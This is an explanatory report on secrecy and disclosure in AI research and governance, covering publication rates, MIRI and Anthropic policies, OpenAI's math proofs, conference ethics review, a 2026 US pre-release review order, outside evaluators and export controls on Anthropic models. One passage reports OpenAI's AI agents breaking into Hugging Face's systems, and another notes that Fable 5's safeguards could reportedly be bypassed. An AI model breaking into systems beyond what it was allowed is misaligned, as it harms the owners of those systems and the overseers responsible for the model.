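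Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* reports that 166 of the companies, more than half, had no qualifying paper, and that the whole group led only 950 of the world's 919,486 AI papers in 2025, about 0.1 per cent. The 16 companies that published most received 92 per cent of the group's citations, and OpenAI alone received 39 per cent. Yet only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more qualifying papers. A company's valuation had practically no correlation with how much it published.

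Ioannidis compares these companies with Theranos, a blood-testing start-up that reached a valuation of $9 billion without any peer-reviewed evidence for its technology and turned out to be a fraud. He asks how anyone can tell whether a company's claims are true without such evidence. That is a fair question about an AI tool for diagnosing disease, but anyone with a subscription can at least try out a chatbot, whereas Theranos did not give outsiders access to its machines.

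The study's main limitation is that it didn't count blog posts or technical reports, which many AI companies use to announce their work. It also missed research that circulates only inside a company and papers with no stated affiliation, as Jang (2026) notes in *기업가치 10억달러 넘는 AI 기업 52.4%는 논문이 0편*. The sample consists of private start-ups, so the results don't cover Google or Meta. Counting papers also doesn't measure how much each one discloses, so a report that omits as much as the one on GPT-4 may count the same toward a company's total as a full description of a new method.

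Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, told Xu that it matters little whether results appear in a journal or on a blog, as long as the company releases enough code, data or weights for others to verify the work and build on it. The researcher Nur Ahmed told Xu that few do so because AI companies often gain little from disclosing an advance, whereas drug companies can patent what they publish. Gans, Murray and Stern's model predicts secrecy when companies gain little from disclosure.

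Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closer to Ghosh's standard. It scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they built their main models, how the models perform and how people use them. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents the result as evidence that the industry is withholding key information. The 2025 edition used new questions and added companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the 18-point drop overstates how much any one company changed. But Stanford's separate 2026 AI Index also found that the most advanced models had become the least transparent, with little disclosed about their training, according to Anews.

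### Secrecy for the sake of safety

In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studied how to keep very capable AI under control, adopted a stricter rule than any of these companies. It announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit from publication.

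MIRI hoped to better understand the foundations of intelligent systems but feared that this would also help people build them. It therefore kept its research secret by default, which let its researchers follow an idea without first wondering whether it would be safe to publish, and saved them the time of writing for outsiders. But secrecy also left donors and other scientists with much less to judge the institute by. When MIRI reported in late 2020 that the research had made less progress than it had hoped, outsiders could not check that assessment or look for what had gone wrong.

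Anthropic sells AI models, so it can't keep all its work private, and it decides what to publish by type of research. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) states that the company generally does not publish work on capabilities, meaning research that makes models better at tasks in general, because it does not want to speed up progress. The company does publish much of its safety research. It also says that it trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It began selling access once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

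Safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research in practice. In 2022 Anthropic published a way of training a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. The method makes a model less likely to help with harmful requests, but it also reduces the need for human labels, so it doesn't clearly meet Bostrom's condition for openness about safety methods.

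The sharpest disagreement concerns interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. Its supporters hope it will let people detect a model's hidden aims or faulty reasoning, but the same understanding can show engineers how to improve a design. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a Transformer that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, published later that year, a Stanford group used tasks modelled on this behaviour to find out why some alternatives to the Transformer did worse at language, then designed a component that could do the tasks.

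In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan concluded that the answer varies by case, depending on how much a finding helps safety and how easily someone could use it to build stronger models. They proposed that researchers first share with a few trusted people any work that could greatly advance capabilities, and publish the rest widely.

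Opponents of secrecy can reply that interpretability is a young field that needs outside critics and recruits, and that every developer will need its methods. The Stanford case is fairly weak evidence against them. It shows that engineers read the literature, but they might have found the same weakness a few months later by trial and error. Hobbhahn and Chan's proposal seems sensible for the rare finding with an obvious engineering use. But it relies on researchers recognising which of their findings are dangerous, as McMillan and Abelson failed to do with neptunium.

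### Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

A developer can easily cite safety whatever its motives. Its choices about what to withhold, from whom, and for how long are therefore better evidence of those motives than its explanations.

| Decision | What stays private | From whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 report (2023) | Architecture, size, data and training method | The public, with a plan to show some outside advisers | No end date |
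| DeepMind embargo (2025) | Strategic papers on generative AI | Everyone outside Google | Six months |
| DeepMind refusals (2025) | Unfavourable comparisons and details of Gemini | Everyone outside Google | No end date |
| MIRI's default (2018) | Most results | Everyone outside MIRI | Until MIRI sees a benefit in release |
| Anthropic's rule (2023) | Capabilities research | Everyone outside Anthropic | No end date |

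A developer worried about misuse should withhold the parts of its research that an attacker could use and release the rest. That worry does not justify DeepMind's refusal to publish poor results for Gemini, since almost nobody could do harm with them. Other omissions are not attempts at secrecy. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025 without a model card, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) described an apparent breach of the company's promises to governments. OpenAI had also published the safety documentation for its Deep Research tool weeks late. Google said the card was "forthcoming" and published it later that month, so the company was most likely in more of a hurry to release the model than to document it.

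The length of a publication delay and the choice of who can see the work in the meantime can also suggest a developer's motive. A uniform six-month delay fits protecting a commercial lead better than preventing misuse, because the risk of harm doesn't fade at the same rate for every paper. A developer that fears criminals can still show its work to vetted defenders or outside examiners, while one that wants to protect its lead will worry most about anyone who could build a competing product.

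None of this works well when the developer's stated fear is a race. A developer that wants to avoid helping careless rivals will hide its best methods for as long as those rivals lack them, and so will a developer that wants to make money. In such cases it helps to look at what the developer gave up by keeping its work secret. MIRI had no product to protect and gave up most of the recognition its staff might have earned, so a commercial motive is implausible. Anthropic gave up revenue, and probably publicity, when it held Claude back in 2022. But its revenue had reached $30 billion by 2026, according to Anews, and the same rule on capabilities research now protects that income. The rule may still serve its original purpose, but outsiders have less reason than in 2022 to take the company's word for it.

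### Public proofs from a private model

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. They came from a model that the company had neither released nor named, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The collection contains 372 families of related results, and a family can include several proofs of the same theorem. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open problem in theoretical computer science.

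OpenAI had been moving towards this for months. Around the beginning of August, it released ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026), in a blog post of the same title, remarked that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a large reward. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a written proof and a version that a computer can check. Later that month, the company said it had solved more than 100 further problems but didn't say which, and mathematicians complained that they had nothing to examine.

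Anyone can now read the arguments in OpenAI's October release and look for errors. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October after a sign error came to light in a proof, and revised fourteen others. About 42 per cent of the main results also have a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof. A reader of a Lean proof doesn't need to trust the model or OpenAI, though an expert still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, and that the result is new and worth having. OpenAI warns that some of the results without a Lean version could contain errors.

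It is much harder to check how the model produced the proofs. OpenAI says it posed about 4,000 problems, which would be one family of results for every eleven problems. That is a useful answer to Willison's complaint, but outsiders don't have the list of failures and can't tell how hard those problems were. The company also told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. It did not publish the prompts or the amount of computation used on each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised people to treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

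Outsiders also can't trace where the model's ideas came from. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes how the Navier–Stokes proof raised questions about outside mathematicians' unpublished research. It asks whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. If mathematicians come to see these companies as rivals for priority, they will have a reason to keep their drafts out of the companies' tools.

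OpenAI had consulted an independent group of mathematicians based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says that OpenAI itself formed the group. The group asked companies to publish results promptly, to disclose the model, the prompts and the computation, and not to turn breakthroughs into marketing. OpenAI followed some of this advice. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) says that the group did not endorse the proofs and that it asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models that scientists can't use. Engadget described the results as confirmed by the group, which therefore appears to be wrong.

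Concern about misuse could explain why OpenAI is withholding the model, since a system that can prove hard theorems may also be able to do more dangerous things. It is a poor explanation for withholding the prompts, because nobody can do much harm with a request to prove the Unique Games Conjecture. If one prompt per paper was enough, publishing them would also have taken little effort. The prompts might help competitors get better mathematics out of their own models, or they might show that the model had more help than the company's account suggests.

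OpenAI can claim credit for the theorems under the rules of science by publishing the proofs, while keeping the model that found them under the rules of technology. Mathematicians are now in much the same position as the biologists who could read about the OncoMouse but couldn't easily get one. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI is working to release its model responsibly but has given no date. Until it does, mathematicians who read the proofs can't ask the model follow-up questions.

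## Who outside the developer reviews AI work before release?

OpenAI published its proofs, which let mathematicians check them. Outsiders can check a paper or a model before release only if the developer cooperates or they have some power over the developer. Conferences review papers, the US government has begun to test models, and developers hire or invite evaluators to examine their models and safety measures.

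| Question | Conference | US government | Evaluator chosen by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do they see? | The paper and its supplements | The model itself | Whatever the developer agrees to show |
| On what grounds can they object? | Harm to people, misuse of data, dangerous applications | Ability to attack computers, measured by a secret test | Anything within the agreed scope |
| How long do they have? | The few months of peer review | Up to 30 days before the first partners get access | As long as the developer allows |
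| Can they stop release? | Only at that conference | Not under the order that created the review, though officials have delayed a release | No |
| Is there an appeal? | Authors can reply before the decision and submit elsewhere after it | The order provides none | The developer doesn't need one |

### Ethics review at conferences

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report by 26 authors from universities, companies and civil society groups, suggested that researchers in areas of special concern assess the risks of their work before publishing it and use that assessment to decide how much to release. Researchers began to debate the idea seriously a year later, when OpenAI held back GPT-2.

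For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers in September and October 2019. They wrote to 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 answered at least part of the survey. Of these, 59 per cent agreed that research institutions should practise pre-release review (20 per cent strongly and 39 per cent somewhat). Support was higher among people who already knew about AI safety or wanted the field to give it more priority.

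The question described review as a strong norm or policy of seriously discussing the ethics of publishing, and it concerned the companies, governments and universities that do the research. So most respondents endorsed discussion within their own institution, which is much weaker than accepting an outsider's veto. While 84 per cent thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22 per cent thought they must always share the trained model. Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers about sharing. Only 17 per cent of those invited took part, and respondents were more likely than non-respondents to be academics.

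In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to submit a statement of their work's likely effects on society, and it sent some papers to ethics advisers. Zhang and colleagues note that the conference rejected four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds.

The Partnership on AI, whose members include AI companies, universities and civil society groups, then made six recommendations for researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. It wanted research leaders to consider harmful consequences earlier in a project and to commend staff who identified them. It wanted conferences and journals to consider such consequences in peer review and to set up a separate review for risky papers. It had also pointed out that researchers are rarely trained to assess risk. It suggested, as one remedy, a pool of experts, bound by confidentiality, who would advise authors on difficult decisions. The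 pool might include security specialists, social scientists and science-fiction writers.

NeurIPS has since replaced the impact statement with a checklist. Under its recent calls for papers, reviewers can flag a submission for ethics reviewers, who then comment on it. The authors can respond to the comments. Ethics reviewers can't reject a paper, but in extreme cases the programme chairs can, however good the science is.

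Researchers can still post a paper online after a conference rejects it on ethical grounds, and companies can skip conferences, as OpenAI did with its report on GPT-4. Conference ethics review has more influence on academics, who need conference papers for their careers, than on the large developers whose models cause most of the concern.

### Should NeurIPS check claims that a model is safe?

Ethics reviewers ask whether a paper could do harm. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the conference should also ask whether outsiders can check a paper's claim that a powerful model is safe enough, adequately protected or fit for release.

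*Open and Controlled Publication* argues that the claims with the largest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce. A researcher who reports a result in image recognition normally provides code, weights and a fixed set of test images. But a developer may report that outside testers found its model gave no significant help with biological weapons. To judge that claim, readers need to know what the testers did, how much help would have counted as significant, and why the developer drew the line there. Developers almost never publish this information.

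Some of the evidence would be dangerous to publish. Test questions about making a pathogen, together with the model's best answers, could help someone who wants to make one. Vishwarupe and colleagues would therefore limit what authors may conclude when others can't examine the evidence, rather than ask them to publish everything.

| Who can examine the evidence | What the authors may claim |
|---|---|
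| Everyone | The full claim |
| A confidential panel or approved auditors, with a public summary and reasons for what is missing | A strong claim, with qualifications |
| Nobody outside | Background only, and never that the model is fit for release |

The panel would consist of five to seven staff of national AI safety institutes and academics without ties to the companies. Anyone who had collaborated with the authors in the previous five years would have to step aside. Reviewers could ask authors to revise a paper or weaken its claims, and the conference could reject a submission if its authors had asked for confidential treatment in bad faith.

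This answers the objection as far as publication goes, because nobody has to publish dangerous material. It would also prevent a problem the Partnership on AI had worried about, where a conference that requires public data rejects a paper because the team withheld its data for safety reasons. But confidential review isn't quite what scientists usually mean by reproducibility, because only a few people inspect the evidence and everyone else has to trust them. The panel would also start with at most five papers a year.

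Developers can avoid the rule by putting their safety claims on their own websites, where most of those claims already appear. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review. Some do, but more than half of the highly valued AI start-ups that Ioannidis and colleagues counted had no qualifying paper.

### The order of 2 June 2026

A government can ask to see the model itself. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of this kind.

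- Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computers.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
- The developer gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

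Under the order, this period ends when the first partners get access, though news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. The public may therefore have to wait longer than 30 days. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that some industry officials had pushed for 14 days.

The order doesn't authorize a compulsory licence, but it contains no appeal procedure and creates no rights enforceable against the government. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, called the scheme "voluntary in form" but pointed to the substantial machinery behind it.

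AI researchers might have preferred a reviewer other than the NSA, which is part of the Department of Defense. In the 2019 survey, those working in the United States rated their trust in the US military at an average of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with the public's 1.56. The researchers gave their highest ratings to non-governmental scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations.

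Some critics thought such a review would be too weak. In May, when the order was still a proposal, Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that the companies under review would be helping to design the process. By the end of June, officials had delayed a release, although the order gave them no formal power to do so.

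### GPT-5.6, customer by customer

On 25 June several outlets reported that the White House had told OpenAI not to release its GPT-5.6 models to the public yet. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (2026) describes a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. The decision came from the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy, reportedly because of concern about cyberattacks.

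OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners and shared their details with the authorities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Reuters' *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports* relayed a 7 July report that the Commerce Department had approved a broad launch, though Reuters could not immediately verify it. OpenAI released the models publicly on 9 July, two weeks after the delay became known.

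This procedure wasn't predictable from the order, which makes the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models it covers and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role. The agencies also hadn't finished the review scheme, so OpenAI had no agreed test to pass. According to Transformer, the government wanted the delay partly to finish building its tests.

### How a voluntary scheme can work as a licence

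Under the order, OpenAI could lawfully have refused. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* quotes a company statement that such a process should not become "the long-term default". But OpenAI complied because it saw this as the best way to get the models to the public soon.

A voluntary scheme can work like a licence if refusing has worse consequences than complying. Less than two weeks before the GPT-5.6 delay, the Commerce Department used an export order to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two models. Other developers could see that the government had a harsher measure available, whether or not it was lawful.

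Suppose, using invented figures, that a new model would earn 10 million a day. A two-week delay would cost the company 140 million, and an order keeping the model off the market for 60 days would cost it 600 million. If refusing the delay could lead to such an order, the company should comply when it thinks the chance of one is above about 23 per cent (140/600). The possibility of an order can be enough to make the company comply, even if officials never issue or mention one.

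A developer can be worse off under such a scheme than under a formal licence. Where the First Amendment applies, the *Freedman* conditions require a deadline for the licensing official's decision and access to a prompt ruling from a judge. A company that agrees to wait has no formal refusal to challenge, and the order has no rule for what happens if the government takes longer than 30 days.

Courts can treat a request as coercion even if officials call it voluntary. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had written to book distributors about titles it found objectionable. The commission could not ban a book, but it mentioned prosecution in its letters, and a distributor stopped selling the listed titles. The publishers sued, but the distributor did not. An AI developer that relied on this case would have to show that officials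 had coerced it and persuade the court that giving customers access to a model is a form of speech. It would also be suing the officials whose approval it needed for its next model.

Observers disagree about whether this informal licensing is good. Transformer said it was better for the government to act without clear standards than not to act at all. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the practice a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

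### Secret rules and a public accord

In late July, nobody outside the government knew how the White House's review of frontier models would work, which models it would cover, or whether it was really voluntary, according to Hess (2026), *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. On 3 August, an official confirmed that the framework was complete but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The next day, the administration briefed a handful of companies and told them that it would not publish the document. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

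Officials have a reason to keep the test secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them. That reason doesn't apply to the deadlines, the list of decision-makers or the procedure for disagreements. In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Companies that haven't seen the rules may also decide not to volunteer, so the review could miss the developers the government knows least about.

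The administration then added a second arrangement on 29 September, when President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the president's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: controls within the company, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. The accord creates no legal requirements and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method.

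At a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. The government approved individual customers for GPT-5.6. These commitments don't give it the power to do so again, but they don't rule it out.

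*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reported in November that CAISI, the government testing centre whose new name includes "Super Intelligence", had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A confidential panel at NeurIPS might have to draw some of its members from this centre.

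### Evaluators whom the developer chooses

Under the accord, firms chosen by the developers do much of the outside checking. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But in October Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

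The talks concerned "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company and may see far more than a customer does. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to a rival. This fear is reasonable because know-how often spreads more easily through people than on paper, as Collins found among the laser builders. The companies discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

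Evaluators may need to disclose a developer's confidential information to explain a risk. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a company put too little effort into training its model to refuse dangerous requests. The evaluator can't support that conclusion without saying how much effort the company made, which the company may regard as a trade secret. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

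US export rules allow a similar confidentiality check in university contracts, and it is harmless there because the researchers' findings are their own. An evaluator's findings are about the sponsor's product and often depend on information from the sponsor, so a clause that protects confidential information can give the sponsor something close to a veto over the results.

The companies' positions seem to have changed within days. Both were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to the two sources, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had already worked with control their own methods, conclusions and what they publish, while it keeps the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information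 and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

Anthropic's exception could matter a lot, because embedded evaluation is new and many evaluators will be inexperienced at it. At the time, Anthropic had named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

Evaluators have published their own conditions. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. No clause about editing can prevent retaliation, since a developer can still decline to invite a critical evaluator back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

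Although it concerned an incident rather than a planned release, an investigation at OpenAI shows how a developer can influence an outside report. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI let two non-profit groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. The groups had planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits, and received more complete records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI removed non-public information from their report. The groups changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They also said they worried that a harsh experience would deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected how they wrote and edited the report.

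*Question mark over AI giants' audits*, a column in the Indian newspaper Financial Express, proposes letting companies correct errors and identify information that would be dangerous to release, but having a separate reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold. The public report would still give the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any serious disagreement. OpenAI's policy partly meets this standard because readers can learn that something important is missing, but they have to take the company's word that it was left out to protect a trade secret and not to avoid embarrassment.

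## Are model weights and access to a model controlled technology?

Before White House officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic, which shut down two models as a result. Whether the department had that power depends partly on what a foreign user receives. Someone who gets a model's weights can copy them and carry them abroad, while someone with hosted access gets only answers. Export law fits the transfer of weights fairly well but fits hosted access badly.

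### Category 4E091

In January 2025, during the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned worldwide licensing of advanced chips, but it also added a category, 4E091, to the Commerce Control List. The category covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as multiplications). It did not cover weights that the developer had published. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this exclusion for leaving most open-source AI outside the controls.

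Suppose a US company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and keeps the weights private. Under this rule, it would generally have needed a licence to send them to a partner in India. If it posts the same weights on a public website, the partner can download them without a licence, and so can a foreign army.

The exclusion follows the general rule that published technology is free of export control, and it has a practical justification. Özcan and colleagues point out that nobody can recall weights after their release, and that users can get round a model's built-in safeguards by training it further. Requiring a licence for a file that thousands of people already have would achieve very little. But the exclusion also meant that the most complete form of release was the least restricted, and a company could have avoided applying for licences by publishing its weights. Few companies would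 do that with a model they sell access to, so the rule depended on developers having a commercial reason for secrecy.

The government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Some accounts, including Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, treat that announcement as the rescission, but the rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. BIS formally removed most of it, including 4E091, on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

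Model weights therefore no longer have their own category. Private weights that count as technology probably now fall under unlisted technology, which usually needs no licence. The company in the example could probably send its file to India without a licence, unless the Commerce Department had told it in writing that it needed one.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small number of vetted defenders.

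Three days later, at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon, the company received an "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The department uses such letters to tell a single company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence for a named transaction or item. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has fairly regularly sent them to US exporters of chips and chip-making equipment to require licences for dealings with particular parties in China. The letter to Anthropic instead covered every foreign national. According to Bloomberg News, which saw a copy, Lutnick ordered the company to apply for an individual licence before any export of the two models, including deemed exports, and threatened it with criminal and civil penalties. Officials cited a report that Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed, but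 Lutnick did not give this reason in the letter.

The order applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States under the deemed-export rule, which was a change from past practice. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from deemed-export controls because it worried about the effect on American business.

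Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company disputed that the report justified recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a statute that sets out a fair and transparent process.

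The order affected businesses that had never dealt with the Commerce Department. A coding tool or sales platform might send requests to Fable 5 automatically, so a company could give its foreign employees access without their logging in to Anthropic's service. National Law Review advised companies to trace such connections before restoring any.

On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. In a second letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, he dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign employees could also use the model again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he had considered the risk of the model being diverted to others and found the safeguards adequate. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in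 force. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because the department knew who would be using it, so the intended audience seems to have mattered more to this decision than what the model could do.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic had agreed to search for security risks and fix them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to work on standards for later models. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations at first.

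The department never published any of this in the Federal Register, the official journal for US agency rules, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, another law firm's analysis, found that the letter lifting the controls gave no criteria for reimposing them and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic negotiated an end to the controls, but its customers had no part in the talks.

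### Is a model "technology"?

The export rules define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, so the department would have to say which item a model is necessary for. Mondaq notes that the letter did not identify one. The definition lists "models" among the forms technology can take, but the word has been there since at least 1996 and does not refer to AI models. Even the AI Diffusion Rule controlled weights rather than models, and did not settle whether a model is technology.

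Weights are easier to classify, because anyone who has them and knows the model's design can run the model. That plausibly makes them information necessary to use it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) treats weights as the technology item itself, although Rozenshtein has argued elsewhere that they are not speech. A piece in the Harvard Law Review also concludes that giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology.

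The department's legal case was therefore strongest inside Anthropic's own offices, where the order looked most intrusive. A Canadian engineer who works directly with the weights probably receives controlled technology, if the weights are controlled at all. But a Canadian in sales who only types questions to the model is in the same position as any customer.

Rozenshtein has also raised the possibility that a model's individual answers are technology if they contain information necessary to develop a controlled item. Just Security published a longer argument for this view. The legal definition doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine produced the information, and a design for a missile guidance system is as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document. The Law Reform Institute tested publicly available models with a specialist in arms-export rules and concluded that the concern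 was not hypothetical.

An advantage of this theory is that a user clearly receives the answer, even if one disputes that they receive the model. But it doesn't support the June letter, in which Lutnick required a licence for the models themselves and did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone build. A rule based on answers would cover the missile design, but not corrections to a French essay or answers that only repeat published information, which is free of export control whatever its source.

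### Is using a hosted model an export?

Does Anthropic export a model when someone in another country uses it? Suppose a programmer in Toronto sends a question to an Anthropic model on a server in Virginia, and the server sends back a few paragraphs of text. The weights stay in Virginia, and the programmer never sees them or the model's design or source code.

The department's earlier advice suggests that it has not. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies across the industry have relied on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026, according to Mondaq. BIS also said in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the technology. Seeing an item briefly is not necessarily enough, and neither is theoretical or potential access to the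 technology.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. Mondaq takes this as a sign that BIS doesn't have the power yet. The bill is modest evidence of that, because legislators sometimes propose bills to remove doubt about existing law, and this one hasn't passed.

The government would probably reply by pointing to distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Anthropic itself has often complained that Chinese developers distill its models. If enough answers let a rival reproduce much of what a model can do, hosted access might amount to a slow release of the model.

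Harvard Law Review compares access to a chatbot with access to object code. An expert can, with a great deal of effort, reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. If the chance of reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a release of technology, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make giving access to a chatbot one.

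That comparison works well for foreigners inside the United States, whom only the deemed-export rule could cover. It helps less with people abroad, since sending object code to another country can be an export in the ordinary sense. Users in Toronto have a simpler defence because Anthropic doesn't send them any code. The distillation argument might justify a cap on the number of questions or a licence for very heavy users, but it doesn't justify the full order, because a developer can't distil a model from one person's afternoon of queries.

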